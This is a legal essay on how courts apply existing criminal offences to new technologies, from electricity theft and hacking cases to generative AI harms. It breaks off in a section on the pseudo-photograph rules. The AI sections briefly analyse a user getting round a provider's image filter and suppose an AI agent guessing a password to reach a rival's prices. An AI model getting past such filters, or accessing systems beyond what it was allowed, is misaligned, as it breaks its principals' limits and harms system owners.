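# How Courts Apply Existing Criminal Law to Generative AI Harms

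## How a criminal statute is made to cover a new technology

A generative model is software trained on many examples to produce new images, sound, video or text on request. People use such models to commit crimes and to do harmful things that may or may not be crimes. Most criminal statutes predate this software, so police, prosecutors and judges work with offences written with cameras, letters, telephones and burglars in mind. Long before computers, courts had to decide how far the words of an old offence could stretch, in cases about stolen electricity, a stolen aeroplane and silent telephone calls. Those decisions still govern what courts may do with a cloned voice or a synthetic picture.

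Suppose a man uses an hour of an audiobook narrator's recordings to clone her voice, then sells new audiobooks in that voice, labelled as synthetic. The narrator loses work as a result and says he has stolen her voice, although he has not deprived her of it.

Suppose a man copies recordings of a woman, uses AI to clone her voice and sells the result. No offence in an older criminal code fits this exactly. Fraud is a poor fit if he deceives no buyer, and he has not broken into a computer. Copyright law may cover the recordings he copied, but her complaint is about the voice. Theft is the closest offence, but in most codes it means taking a thing away from somebody, and she still has her voice.

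### Act, object and mental element

To decide whether an offence covers a case, lawyers first divide the offence into the act (what the defendant did), the object (the thing or person he did it to) and the mental element (the knowledge or intention that the prosecution must prove along with the act). In the National Motor Vehicle Theft Act, the American statute at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the act is transporting something between states, the object is a stolen motor vehicle, and the mental element is knowing that it was stolen. If any part is missing, the defendant has not committed the offence. A haulier who carries a stolen car from Illinois to Oklahoma in good faith lacks the knowledge, and one who knowingly carries a stolen piano is not transporting a motor vehicle.

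Theft is structured the same way: a person must take a thing that belongs to someone else and intend to keep it. In the narrator's case, intent is fairly easy to establish, since the man meant to have the use of her voice for himself. The harder questions are whether a voice is a thing and whether copying it counts as taking it.

Generative models complicate every part of an offence, partly because of what they produce and partly because of how many people are involved. They can produce a realistic picture of an event that never happened, a recording in a living person's voice, a video, or any quantity of fluent text in the manner of a bank, a lover or a lawyer. Each output involves a user, who typed the request, and a provider, the person or company that builds, publishes or hosts the model. Often the output also contains the face or voice of a real person, who may never hear of it, though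 sometimes the person in the picture does not exist. It is unclear whether a picture that no camera took is a photograph, and whether a user who typed a sentence performed the act of making what the software drew. The provider may know that some users will do harm with the model while knowing nothing about any one of them, and that knowledge is hard to fit to a mental element written with a single offender in mind.

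### Three ways to close a gap

When existing offences do not clearly cover harmful conduct, the law can respond in three ways. A court can interpret an existing offence broadly enough to include the conduct. A legislature can change one of the offence's terms, which is called a definitional amendment, or it can create a new offence. Britain has tried all three for conduct involving computers. In 1988 the House of Lords refused to treat the use of somebody else's password as forgery (*R v Gold and Schifreen*). Parliament responded with new hacking offences in 1990, and in 1994 it added the word "pseudo-photograph" to an older offence about indecent photographs of children.

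The choice between new legislation and a broad judicial reading of an existing offence matters most to a defendant already on trial. A legislature cannot criminalise his conduct retroactively, because Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, like the US Constitution's ban on ex post facto laws, forbids punishing people for acts that were not offences when they committed them. An amendment or a new offence therefore applies only to later conduct. A judge's broad reading applies to the defendant's own conduct, even though he acted before anyone had announced that reading. This makes broad readings attractive to prosecutors and is also why the law limits them.

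### The principle of legality and the theft of electricity

The principle of legality (*nullum crimen sine lege*) limits how far courts can extend a criminal statute. Under this principle, no one may be punished for conduct the law did not already define as a crime. It binds judges as well as legislatures. Judges may interpret an offence by reading its words to cover a new case, but they may not use analogy to punish a case that lies outside the words because it resembles one inside them. This distinction is much harder to apply to an actual case than to state, and German law students learn it through the example of electricity.

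In the 1890s, people in Germany were tapping current from the new electrical networks without paying. The German criminal code defined theft as taking a *Sache*, a thing, which lawyers understood to mean something physical that fills space, whether solid, liquid or gas. Burning a neighbour's lighting gas was therefore theft, but taking a force, such as the power of steam or falling water, was not. The Reichsgericht, then the highest German court, held in two decisions that electricity was not a thing and that taking it was not theft (Brodowski 2010, *Strafbare Entziehung elektrischer Energie durch Aufladen eines Mobiltelefons?*). Tapping a cable closely resembled stealing, and non-lawyers would probably have called it that, but the court would not convict on the basis of a resemblance.

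The legislature moved quickly. According to *Elektrizität*, an index entry in the Reichstagsprotokolle (the parliamentary record), the bill had its first reading on 27 February 1900, went to a committee of fourteen members, and had its third reading on 23 March. The law is dated 9 April. The *Gesetz betr. die Bestrafung der Entziehung elektrischer Arbeit* (1900) made it a crime to draw another's electrical energy from an installation, intending to appropriate it unlawfully, through a conductor not meant for the proper drawing of energy. This is a technology-specific offence, meaning one that names or describes a particular technology. It closed the gap for people who tapped cables or bypassed meters.

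The special offence of taking electricity also left small gaps, which lawyers were still exploring more than a century later. In 2009 a German employer dismissed a worker for charging his phone at work, at a reported cost of 0.00014 euros, and later withdrew the dismissal. Whether such charging is a crime depends on the conductor used to draw the current. Switching on the employer's electric stove without permission is no offence, because the stove's own cable is there for drawing current. On a widely held view, plugging in one's own charger may be an offence if the employer has forbidden it. Brodowski points out that on this view the decisive fact can be whether the plug was already in the socket, and he proposes asking instead whether the owner set the socket aside for general use. Some of his colleagues would drop the special offence, arguing that electrons are matter and the ordinary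 theft provision could cover them. He replies that the culprit wants to use the energy, while the electrons barely move and mostly balance out. He also notes that the offence is in regular use, with 882 cases in 2007.

The Dutch Supreme Court reached the opposite result on much the same conduct. A man had stopped his electricity meter from time to time to use current for free, and on 23 May 1921 the court treated this as the theft of a "good" belonging to the electricity company. Dommering (2013) reports in *De door het recht bestuurde wereld is altijd virtueel geweest* that the court's reason was that electricity is susceptible to human control. No new statute was necessary. The Germans had asked what electricity physically is, whereas the Dutch court asked what people can do with it.

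The courts differed in how much weight they gave to the ordinary limits of the word and how much to the interest the offence protects. The wording itself does not explain much of the difference, though "good" is perhaps a broader term than "thing". The Philippine Supreme Court (1911) had already found a customer in Manila guilty of larceny for running current past his meter with a jumper wire. An East German ruling in the law journal Neue Justiz (1971) held that *Sachen*, in a theft provision of the East German code, covers electrical energy. *Sachen* is the plural of the word on which the Reichsgericht had acquitted.

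A court that applies an existing legal term to new technology has to decide case by case what the term covers, as the Dutch Supreme Court has done with the word "good". In 1982 it held that money in a bank account is a good because of the function money has in society. In 1995 it held that a PIN code is not, since it is a series of digits in somebody's mind. In 1996 it found that an employee who took diskettes home and copied his company's data had not committed embezzlement, because a person who controls a good loses that control when somebody else gains it, and the company still had its data. In 2012 it held that two youths had committed theft when they beat and threatened a thirteen-year-old boy until he opened his account in the online game RuneScape, then transferred a virtual amulet and a virtual mask to an account of their own. The objects had real value for the players, who had put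 time and effort into getting them, and the boy had sole control over them and lost it.

Each of these rulings is defensible, but Dommering doubts that anybody could have predicted the series. He thinks the distinction between "goods" and "data" has confused more than it has helped and has reduced legal certainty. He even doubts the starting point, because he thinks the man with the stopped meter interfered with the measuring of his use more than he took any energy. In the RuneScape case, the court conceded that some objects have features of both goods and data, and that the outcome then depends heavily on the circumstances and on how the judge weighs them. This gives little help to somebody who wants to know in advance whether an act would be theft.

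### Fair warning: the aeroplane case

The Supreme Court had the same worry in *McBoyle*. McBoyle arranged for an aeroplane he knew was stolen to be moved from Ottawa, Illinois, to Guymon, Oklahoma, and a federal court sentenced him to three years in prison and a $2,000 fine. The Act defined "motor vehicle" as an automobile, a truck, a wagon, a motorcycle or "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane is self-propelled and does not run on rails. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Supreme Court, admitted that "vehicle" can mean something that travels by air, but reversed the conviction.

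In McBoyle v. United States (1931), the Supreme Court held that a federal law against transporting stolen motor vehicles did not cover aeroplanes. Justice Holmes gave three reasons. In everyday speech, "vehicle" suggests something that moves on land, and the Act's list of cars, trucks and motorcycles reinforces that meaning. Aeroplanes were well known when Congress passed the Act in 1919, yet nobody mentioned them in the reports or debates. The third reason, which later courts have found most useful, is fairness. Holmes accepted that criminals seldom study the text before they steal, but thought people should have fair warning "in language that the common world will understand". He concluded that courts should not stretch the statute to cover aeroplanes merely because the reasons behind it seem to fit them too, or because they guess that Congress would have chosen broader words had it thought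 of the case. That left any extension to Congress.

American law has a further protection, the rule of lenity, under which a court reads a criminal statute in the defendant's favour if the statute is still ambiguous after interpretation. A judge who thinks the text, context and purpose together yield an answer does not apply lenity. The ban on analogy is stricter in this respect, because it applies even when the judge has no doubt that the legislature would have wanted a conviction.

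### Statutes that are "always speaking"

English judges have put more weight on keeping old statutes useful. In the House of Lords' *Regina v. Burstow, Regina v. Ireland* (1997), the older law was the Offences against the Person Act 1861 and the technology was the telephone. Over three months in 1994, Robert Ireland repeatedly rang three women, mostly at night, and stayed silent or breathed heavily. Burstow harassed a woman for eight months, making silent and abusive calls, sending offensive cards and a menacing note, and secretly photographing her. The women suffered psychiatric illness, and Burstow's victim had severe depression. The Act punished causing "bodily harm", and both men argued that this phrase in a Victorian statute could not cover psychiatric illness.

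Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech on this point, agreed that the legislators of 1861 would not have had psychiatric illness in mind, but said that this did not matter. He adopted the maxim of Lord Thring, a nineteenth-century draftsman, that an Act should be "always speaking". Courts therefore interpret its words in light of present knowledge, and medicine no longer separates mind from body as it did in 1861. So "bodily harm" includes a recognised psychiatric illness. According to The Independent's law report, *Regina v Burstow; Regina v Ireland*, the Lords also held that a person can inflict grievous bodily harm, within the meaning of the offence, without using physical violence against the victim.

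This approach has two limits. Lord Steyn accepted that some statutes deal with a particular grievance and may have to keep their historical meaning. He also relied on an earlier Court of Appeal ruling, *Chan-Fook*, which had confined psychiatric harm to identifiable clinical conditions and excluded mere fear, distress or panic. Expert evidence could therefore help a jury decide whether a victim's condition fell within the wider meaning.

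Holmes and Steyn were closer in approach than their results suggest. Both asked what the words mean and gave little weight to what the drafters had in mind. A statute against moving stolen cars between states comes close to what Steyn called a particular grievance, and nothing learned about aeroplanes after 1919 could have changed the meaning of "vehicle". Bodily harm was a broad idea from the start, and medical knowledge later showed more of what it covered. The judges did differ in attitude, since Holmes left the problem to the legislature while Steyn solved it with existing law. Steyn went to the 1861 Act only after considering newer, more specific offences. One made it a crime to use the telephone persistently to cause annoyance or needless anxiety, but carried at most six months in prison. Another, the serious offence in a 1997 harassment statute, was not yet in force and would have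 been hard to prove against a caller who says nothing. He thought these offences ill suited to the problem and turned to the old general ones because they were stronger.

### What a defendant could have foreseen

If judges may develop the law in this way, courts need a test for when doing so violates the principle of legality. The test that binds the member states of the Council of Europe comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of S.W. v. the United Kingdom* (1995). English common law had long held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. S.W. forced his wife to have intercourse on 18 September 1990. The Court of Appeal held in March 1991 that the immunity no longer existed, and the trial court convicted S.W. in April. He complained that the judges had made his act a crime after the fact.

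The European Court of Human Rights repeated that Article 7 forbids extending the criminal law to an accused person's detriment, "for instance by analogy". It added that the law in every legal system needs interpretation and has to adapt to changing circumstances, so Article 7 allows courts to clarify an offence gradually, case by case. The result must be consistent with the essence of the offence, and the defendant must have been able to reasonably foresee it, with legal advice if need be. The court found unanimously that S.W. could have foreseen his conviction, because English courts had been making exceptions to the marital immunity for rape since 1949 and its removal was the evident next step.

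Whether the man could have foreseen the change in the law is debatable. The Law Commission, which proposes reforms of English law, had completed a paper on the subject the day before the crime. The paper proposed abolishing the marital rape immunity but also described it as generally accepted law. Before the case reached the court, the European Commission of Human Rights had divided eleven to six in the government's favour. One dissenting opinion, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, argued that not even a lawyer could have told the man what was coming. The judges also reasoned that rape is so manifestly degrading that convicting him could not offend against the purpose of Article 7. That reason has little to do with foreseeability, and it suggests that the more obviously wrong the conduct is, the less warning a defendant can insist on. This would help a prosecutor whose AI case involves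 plain cruelty, but would do very little for one whose case depends on a technical point about data.

Recent judgments have applied the test to digital technology, with mixed results. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of R.B. v. Italy* (2026) concerned the offence of producing child sexual abuse material. In 2000 Italy's highest criminal court had required proof of a real risk that the material would spread, but in 2018 it dropped that requirement, reasoning that the devices people now use carry that risk. R.B. had acted between 2014 and 2016, before the change. The European Court found no violation because the new reading stayed within the words of the statute, did not reverse settled case law, and applied the offence to circumstances that the earlier rulings had not assessed. Some judges dissented. Another, who agreed with the outcome, complained in a separate opinion that the court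 has never made clear which elements of an offence a defendant must be able to foresee.

That opinion recalls a 2023 Turkish case, *Yüksel Yalçınkaya*, which had the opposite outcome. Turkish courts had treated the use of ByLock, a messaging application, as enough to make somebody a member of an armed terrorist organisation. The offence requires an "organic link" with the group, shown by continuity, diversity and intensity, and using an application is not part of that requirement. The European Court of Human Rights held that the convictions were unforeseeable, though six judges thought the flaw was in the evidence and did not concern Article 7. On 5 May 2026, its Grand Chamber again found a violation of Article 7 in a case about membership of such an organisation, *Yasak v. Türkiye*, by eleven votes to six, according to *Grand Chamber Finds Violation of Article 7 in Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026),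 a notice by the European Criminal Bar Association, which had taken part in the case.

### Three questions for any extension

The cases raise three questions about applying an existing offence to a new technology: whether the offence's words cover the case, whether its purpose does, and whether the defendant could have foreseen that it would apply. If the words do not cover the case, a court cannot rely on the purpose instead. The Reichsgericht and Holmes both held this, even though they thought the defendants deserved punishment.

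Convicting a man of theft for copying a narrator's voice with AI would extend the statute by analogy. In Germany, the wording does not cover him because a voice is not a "thing", just as electricity was not. The wording does not cover him in the Netherlands either, because under the test from the diskette case the narrator has not lost control of her voice. A prosecutor would cite RuneScape and argue that she too built up something of value through years of effort, but the boy in that case no longer had his amulet. The purpose of the statute is more evenly balanced. Theft law protects people against others who take what is theirs, which is how the narrator sees the copying, but a gifted impressionist could always have read books in her voice, and nobody called impressionists thieves. A conviction would also have been hard to foresee, since no line of decisions was heading towards theft by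 imitation, and a lawyer consulted beforehand would probably have talked about civil claims. If the conduct deserves punishment, a legislature has to make it a crime, and the new law would apply only to later cases.

Suppose instead that the same man sets the program to telephone the narrator every night for months, speaking to her in her own voice, and she develops a depressive illness. In England the charge would be inflicting grievous bodily harm under the Act of 1861, and the answers would be different. The Act's words cover serious psychiatric illness without requiring a blow, and its purpose of protecting people from injury plainly covers her. Since 1997 any solicitor could have warned him that such calls might be a crime. It hardly matters that a machine does the talking, since Ireland's victims received silent calls. If she is frightened and miserable but not clinically ill, the charge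 fails, and the prosecutor must rely on the lesser offences that Lord Steyn found inadequate. The prosecution must also prove the mental element, which nobody disputed in 1997 because both men had made the calls themselves. A man who told a program only to "get her attention", and left it to choose the hour, the voice and the number of calls, would have much more room to dispute that element.

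## Computer misuse: from property crimes to unauthorised access

Prosecutors began applying old offences to computers in the 1970s, when people started using telephone lines to read, copy and alter other people's data. They could easily prosecute many computer crimes under existing law. As the American law professor Orin Kerr (2003) points out in *Cybercrime's Scope*, a death threat is the same crime whether it comes by e-mail or by telephone. Prosecutors had more difficulty with what Kerr calls computer misuse, which means exceeding the privileges a computer's owner has granted or stopping other people from using theirs. Hacking resembles trespass and burglary, but Kerr found no American prosecution that had used either offence against a hacker, because both require a person to physically enter a property. Prosecutors therefore tried charging hackers with damage, forgery, theft and fraud.

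### Altered data as criminal damage

English prosecutors had the most success with the Criminal Damage Act 1971, which protects tangible property. In *Cox v Riley* (1986), the defendant had erased a program from a plastic circuit card that made a saw cut wood to set designs. He argued that a program is not tangible, which is correct according to Ormerod and Laird's textbook chapter *Computer misuse offences* (2021). But he was charged with damaging the card, which was tangible and could not run the saw until somebody reprogrammed it.

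Nicholas Whiteley made much the same argument in *R v Whiteley* (1991), saying that he had damaged only information. He had broken into an academic computer system and altered the magnetic particles on its disks, which deleted some files and added others. The Court of Appeal held that he had damaged the disks because he had impaired their usefulness. *R v Whiteley (Nicholas)* (1991), a case note from the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association, records that he was cleared of damaging the hardware.

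Ormerod and Laird defend both rulings because temporary impairment already counted as damage, and they cannot distinguish *Cox v Riley* from *Fisher*, an 1865 case in which a man put a steam engine out of order without breaking it. On that view, the courts were interpreting "damage" much as earlier judges had. But the offence still requires a change to something, so prosecutors needed another offence for a hacker who only reads a file.

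### The search for a false instrument

Between October 1984 and January 1985, Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold used other people's customer numbers and passwords to enter Prestel, an information service that British Telecom ran over telephone lines. They read information they had no right to see, altered stored data and ran up charges on customers' accounts, mostly to show that they could. A jury convicted them of forgery, the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions, and the prosecution appealed to the House of Lords in *Regina v Stephen William Gold and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988).

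Under the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, a forger makes a "false instrument", intending that somebody will accept it as genuine and act on it to their own or another person's prejudice. The instrument could be a disc, a tape, a sound track or another device that records or stores information electronically, and the "somebody" could be a computer. But Gold and Schifreen had typed numbers on keyboards at home and had made no card, letter or disc. The indictment merely repeated the Act's words about a device, and apparently nobody asked which device the prosecution meant until the trial judge asked the prosecutor after the evidence. The judge then left the jury to decide whether there had been an instrument.

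When a user typed his number, it travelled down the line as electronic impulses to a section of the Prestel computer, which held it briefly while checking it against the customer records. That section consisted of chips or magnetic cores. In the Lords, the prosecution argued that the section became a false instrument while it held somebody else's number and password, and that the hackers made the instrument by typing them in.

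Lord Brandon rejected this because of the words "recorded" and "stored", which he said ordinarily mean keeping something for an appreciable time so as to retrieve it later. Prestel held the numbers for a moment and then wiped them, so there was no instrument. He therefore did not need to decide whether it was false.

The Court of Appeal had found two further problems. A forged document normally carries both a message about itself (that it is a cheque, say) and a message for the reader to act on (that the bank should pay a certain sum), and the impulses did not carry both. The prosecution's case also treated the same part of the computer as both the false instrument and the thing it deceived. The judges called the prosecution a "Procrustean attempt" to force the facts into an unsuitable Act. The Lords agreed and saw no reason to regret the result.

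Lord Brandon's reason is narrow, because it would not have applied if Prestel had kept a permanent log of every password. The hackers' guilt would then have depended on a design choice unrelated to what they did. The objection about the self-deceiving machine is more serious, but the Lords left it undecided. The Court of Appeal had described the conduct more simply, as dishonestly gaining access to a data bank by a trick, and said that this was not a crime but that Parliament could make it one.

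### Stolen time and copied software

American prosecutors mostly relied on theft law. Charles Lund, a doctoral student in statistics at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, needed the university's computer for his dissertation. His adviser neglected to arrange access, so Lund used other people's accounts. An investigator recovered seven keys to other people's boxes at the computer centre, and the centre's director estimated that Lund might have used as much as $26,384.16 worth of computer time.

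In *Lund v. Commonwealth* (1977), the Supreme Court of Virginia reversed Lund's conviction for grand larceny. The statute covered "goods and chattels" that a thief could take and carry away, and the court would not read it to include time, services or the use of a machine. The print-outs were goods, but the director had valued them as scrap paper. The legislature responded in 1978 by making computer time property, and it passed a general computer crimes act in 1984, according to *Virginia Business Torts* (2019), a Virginia CLE handbook for lawyers.

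Bertram Seidlitz did worse in the federal courts. Six months after resigning as head of security for a computer centre in Maryland, he dialled in under another user's initials and copied the source code of its WYLBUR software. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, the federal offence of using interstate communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deceit. He said he had meant to show the company how weak its security was. The Fourth Circuit upheld his conviction in *United States of America v. Bertram E. Seidlitz* (1978). It held that a jury could treat the software as the company's property because the company had spent heavily on adapting it, had a multi-million-dollar competitive advantage from it and had tried to keep outsiders away from it. Those reasons explain why the software was valuable but not how the company had lost something it still had, the point on which the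 Dutch courts later acquitted the employee with the diskettes.

Kerr thinks the American judges were in effect deciding whether anybody had been hurt. A drug enforcement agent who downloaded the names of undercover colleagues, planning to sell them to dealers, was guilty of converting government property. An intelligence employee who stored hundreds of documents about ballroom dancing on a classified computer was not guilty of that offence, and a tax official who looked up his acquaintances' returns out of curiosity was not guilty of fraud. Kerr grants that the outcomes have a rough appeal, but objects that theft had turned into a general law of harm, under which a user would learn whether he had stolen something only after a court had looked at the consequences. Donald Ingraham, a state prosecutor, made a similar objection in 1980, comparing the practice to abolishing burglary and charging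 every intruder with stealing the use of the floor space.

### The offences that replaced them

Five days after the Lords cleared Gold and Schifreen, a Home Office minister told Parliament that the government would wait for the Law Commission (Hansard, 1988). The Commission had at first meant to criminalise only hacking, but computer manufacturers, software firms and banks persuaded it to propose two further offences. It chose not to propose extending the Criminal Damage Act 1971 to data because it thought the idea of damaging something intangible was too uncertain, and because it did not want to punish people who altered data recklessly, as the Act would have done.

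The Computer Misuse Act came into force on 29 August 1990. Parliament has amended it several times, and its main offences are now these:

| Section | What the prosecution must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The defendant caused a computer to perform a function, intending to secure access to any program or data and knowing that the access was unauthorised | 2 years |
| 2 | He committed the section 1 offence intending to commit, or to help somebody commit, a further serious offence | 5 years |
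| 3 | He did an act in relation to a computer that he knew to be unauthorised, intending to impair a computer, program or data, or being reckless about it | 10 years |
| 3ZA | He did such an act, it caused or seriously risked grave damage to people, the environment, the economy or national security, and he intended this or was reckless about it | Life in the gravest cases, otherwise 14 years |

Gold and Schifreen would have committed the section 1 offence as soon as they typed the first password. A person with the required intention and knowledge can commit it by switching a computer on, even if he fails to gain access. The Act does not define "computer", because the Commission thought trying to would be foolish. Ormerod and Laird find it odd that reading somebody's files on a screen is a crime while reading them in a filing cabinet generally is not, but they accept the difference, partly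 because a hacker can reach the files from the other side of the world.

The new offences had drawbacks. In Hansard's *Computer Misuse Bill* (1990), the Conservative MP Emma Nicholson warned that treating sabotage by software as computer misuse would deprive the police of the search power that came with criminal damage. *Whiteley* weakened the argument for the Act a few months after it took effect, when the Court of Appeal readily upheld a hacker's conviction under the older law. MacEwan (2008) argues in *The Computer Misuse Act 1990* that the government should have waited, let the judges develop the law and studied the problem properly. But *Whiteley* concerned altered disks, and waiting would not have made the use of a stolen password criminal damage.

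Florida passed the first American computer crime statute in 1978. Congress followed in 1984 with a federal law that it broadened in 1986 as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Most of the Act's offences require access to a computer "without authorization" and a further element, such as obtaining private information or causing damage. Some also apply to a person who "exceeds authorized access", meaning that he uses permitted access to a computer to obtain or alter information he "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". Since 1994 victims have also been able to sue under the Act, so judges often interpret its criminal terms in disputes between businesses.

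### Who decides what is authorised

Kerr calls it naive to think of these statutes as trespass laws for computers, as legislators did. A person knows when he has entered a house, and he can see from a fence or a sign that he is unwelcome. On a network, even the meaning of "access" is uncertain. The Kansas statute defined it to include approaching a computer. Prosecutors there charged a man who had dialled a telephone company's computers, but they had no proof that he got past the password screen. The state's highest court refused to apply the statute's definition, in part because it could make standing near a computer a crime.

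"Authorisation" is even more difficult, because a computer's owner can limit it either with a barrier, such as a password, or by announcing a rule. Kerr imagines a student researching the Ku Klux Klan who clicks through a notice saying that only white supremacists may enter the site. If breaking a rule makes access unauthorised, she has committed a crime, and any website owner can decide what is criminal. Kerr argued that users should be liable only if they get round a barrier in the code.

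English courts first met the problem in cases about insiders. In *DPP v Bignell* (1998), two police officers had asked computer operators to look up cars on the Police National Computer for private reasons. The High Court held that the officers had authority to access the data and that the Computer Misuse Act 1990 did not cover their misuse of it. J.C. Smith, a leading writer on criminal law, replied that someone he let into his study to read his books would have no authority to come in and drink his sherry. The House of Lords later criticised the reasoning in *Bignell* in a case about an American Express employee who had permission to open certain accounts but opened others. Under English law, an employee can therefore commit the offence by going beyond the limits of her permission, even if her password works.

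#### Five million e-mails

David Lennon was sixteen when an insurance company dismissed him. In revenge, he ran a program that kept sending e-mail to the company's servers until somebody stopped it. The servers received roughly five million messages. At the time, section 3 punished unauthorised "modification" of a computer's contents, and both sides accepted that adding e-mails was a modification. Lennon argued that the company ran the servers to receive e-mail, so it had consented to each message and therefore to all of them. The trial judge agreed that there was no case to answer.

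In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006), the High Court disagreed with the lower court and held that consent to receive email has limits. The judges compared an email user to a householder, who lets strangers walk up to his door but does not consent to burglars on the path or rubbish choking his letter box. Mr Justice Jack suggested imagining that Lennon had asked the company for permission first. It would have been puzzled that he bothered to ask about sending one email on his dismissal, and would plainly have refused the rest. Lennon's lawyer argued that the law was too uncertain to satisfy Article 7 because nobody could say which message made the sending a crime. The judge answered that Lennon had meant to disrupt the system from the start and had set everything off with a single action.

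The result seems right, but the judges had to infer from the sender's purpose a limit on consent that the company had never stated. Lennon eventually pleaded guilty, so no court examined the question further. Later that year Parliament passed a replacement, the present section 3, which does not require any modification. It still requires the act to be unauthorised, so a defendant can argue that the owner consented.

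#### MySpace and the licence plate

American prosecutors tried to extend the concept of unauthorised access much further in the case of Lori Drew. She helped set up a false profile on the social network MySpace that was used to deceive and torment a thirteen-year-old girl, Megan Meier, who later killed herself. No offence obviously covered this conduct, so prosecutors argued that MySpace's terms of service forbade false profiles and that everybody who used one had therefore accessed the company's computers without authorisation. A jury convicted Drew of a misdemeanour.

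In *United States of America v. Lori Drew* (2009), Judge George Wu of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California threw out the verdict. He ruled that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would be unconstitutionally vague if a deliberate breach of a website's terms were enough to violate it. *Lori Drew Criminal Case Ends With a Whimper*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that MySpace's terms also banned things like "sexually suggestive imagery", and websites don't generally draft such rules with the care that a criminal statute requires. The prosecutors had no crime that matched Drew's cruel act, so they charged her over her breach of MySpace's terms, which in effect made MySpace the victim.

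In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money, although his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Justice Amy Coney Barrett described a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system or a particular part of it, such as a file or database. Because Van Buren could enter the database, his motive made no difference. Under the English cases, an officer who runs such a search himself for private purposes can be guilty.

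The justices expressly left open whether only technical barriers can lower a gate, or whether a contract or policy can do so too. According to an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, the test may depend on authentication, the process of proving who the user is, because in another footnote the Court compared its reading to the Act's ban on selling passwords. Kerr had already moved in that direction in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2015), where he argued that if an owner requires authentication, access is unauthorised unless the person entering is the authenticated user or that user's agent.

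### AI services and AI-written malware

A generative model runs on computers, so a person who breaks into the service that hosts it commits an ordinary access offence. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group of people in a federal court in Virginia under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and other laws, accusing them of using customers' stolen access keys and selling others the use of its AI image service. An access key is a secret code that identifies a customer's software, and it serves the same purpose as the passwords Gold and Schifreen borrowed. On the facts Microsoft alleged, the claim under the Act passes the authentication test, and the Act separately forbids trafficking in passwords "or similar information". Under the Act, however, the access would have been just as unauthorised if the buyers had made only harmless images.

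The case is different when a paying customer uses his own account to get the model to produce an image that the provider's terms forbid. If the terms are the only obstacle, a prosecutor would be repeating the argument that failed against Drew. If there is also a filter, the answer depends on which of Kerr's tests a court prefers. Under his 2003 proposal, the customer may have got round a barrier in the code. Under the 2015 version, he is the authenticated user and has entered no part of the system that was closed to him. The second answer is closer to *Van Buren*, since a filter governs what the software will produce and does not shut the customer out of any file or database, so treating it as a gate would extend that decision.

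English law gives prosecutors more scope. In *Lennon*, Mr Justice Jack considered whether the computer's owner would have consented if asked, and a provider would not consent to someone generating images it forbids. But under that test, every knowing breach of a provider's rules could be a crime. *Lennon* concerned an attack meant to disable a company's e-mail, and a court could reasonably confine its reasoning to conduct of that kind.

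Malware written with a chatbot is a simpler matter. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court gave a 25-year-old man a suspended three-year sentence for using several generative AI services to create a program like ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. He could be convicted without breaking into a computer, because Japan's Penal Code makes it an offence to create a program that gives computers harmful commands without a legitimate reason. The offence depends on what the program does and what its maker intends, so it hardly matters that a chatbot helped write it. Britain has a comparable offence in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, which covers making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in computer misuse. Parliament enacted it in 2006, and it took effect in England and Wales in October 2008.

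AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can make the mental element harder to prove. A user who tells an agent to break into whatever company it can is within section 1, because his intention need not be directed at any particular computer or data. But if he only tells it to find out a rival's prices, and it guesses a password to do so, he did not know that the access would be unauthorised. Section 3 does little more to help the prosecution, because although recklessness about the damage is enough, the defendant must still have known that the act was unauthorised.

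Access can also be disputed when an AI agent acts for a user who is authorised to use the account. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, partly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, over a browser whose agent shops in customers' Amazon accounts. The customers had agreed to this, but Amazon had not. Under Kerr's 2015 principle, the customer's permission should be enough because the principle covers the authenticated user "or his agent", although Kerr was not writing about shopping software. If the system owner's wishes decide the matter, as they did in *Lennon*, Amazon has the better argument. The case is civil, but American courts generally read the Act the same way in civil and criminal cases. A ruling that Amazon's refusal makes the access unauthorised could therefore expose people to prosecution for sending an agent into their own accounts.

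## What counts as a photograph: the British pseudo-photograph rules

Parliament wrote new offences to deal with hackers, but for indecent images of children it has mostly kept an old offence and changed the meaning of one word in it, "photograph". The offence comes from the Protection of Children Act 1978, which applies in England and Wales. The original text, reproduced in Hansard's *Protection Of Children Bill* (1978), made it a crime "to take, or permit to be taken, any indecent photograph of a child", and defined a child as a person under sixteen. The Act also punished anyone who distributed or showed such photographs, or possessed them for that purpose. Possession for private use became an offence in 1988.

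The *Protection of Children Act 1978* did not define "photograph", but section 7 listed some things the word covered. In 1991, the list included films and "a copy of an indecent photograph or film". The word "copy" became important once people began storing pictures on computers.

### Computer data as a copy

Alban Fellows worked at Birmingham University and kept a large library of indecent pictures of children on its computer system. People could open it over the internet with a password he gave them. Stephen Arnold had supplied up to thirty of the pictures. Police arrested both men before Parliament amended the Act in 1994, so the prosecution had to rely on the older wording. Akdeniz (1997) reports in *The Regulation of Pornography and Child Pornography on the Internet* that they argued at trial that pictures on a hard disc were not photographs. The judge ruled against them, and they pleaded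 guilty. He sentenced Fellows to three years in prison and Arnold to six months.

The Court of Appeal dismissed their appeals in September 1996 (*R v Fellows and Arnold*). Lord Justice Evans accepted that a disc is not a photograph. But the disc held data, invisible to the eye, that a computer could use to produce an exact print of the original, and nothing in the Act restricted the form of a copy. The data were therefore a copy of an indecent photograph, which section 7 treated as a photograph. According to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, which monitors media law, the court also held that Fellows had "distributed or shown" the pictures by making them available to other computer users.

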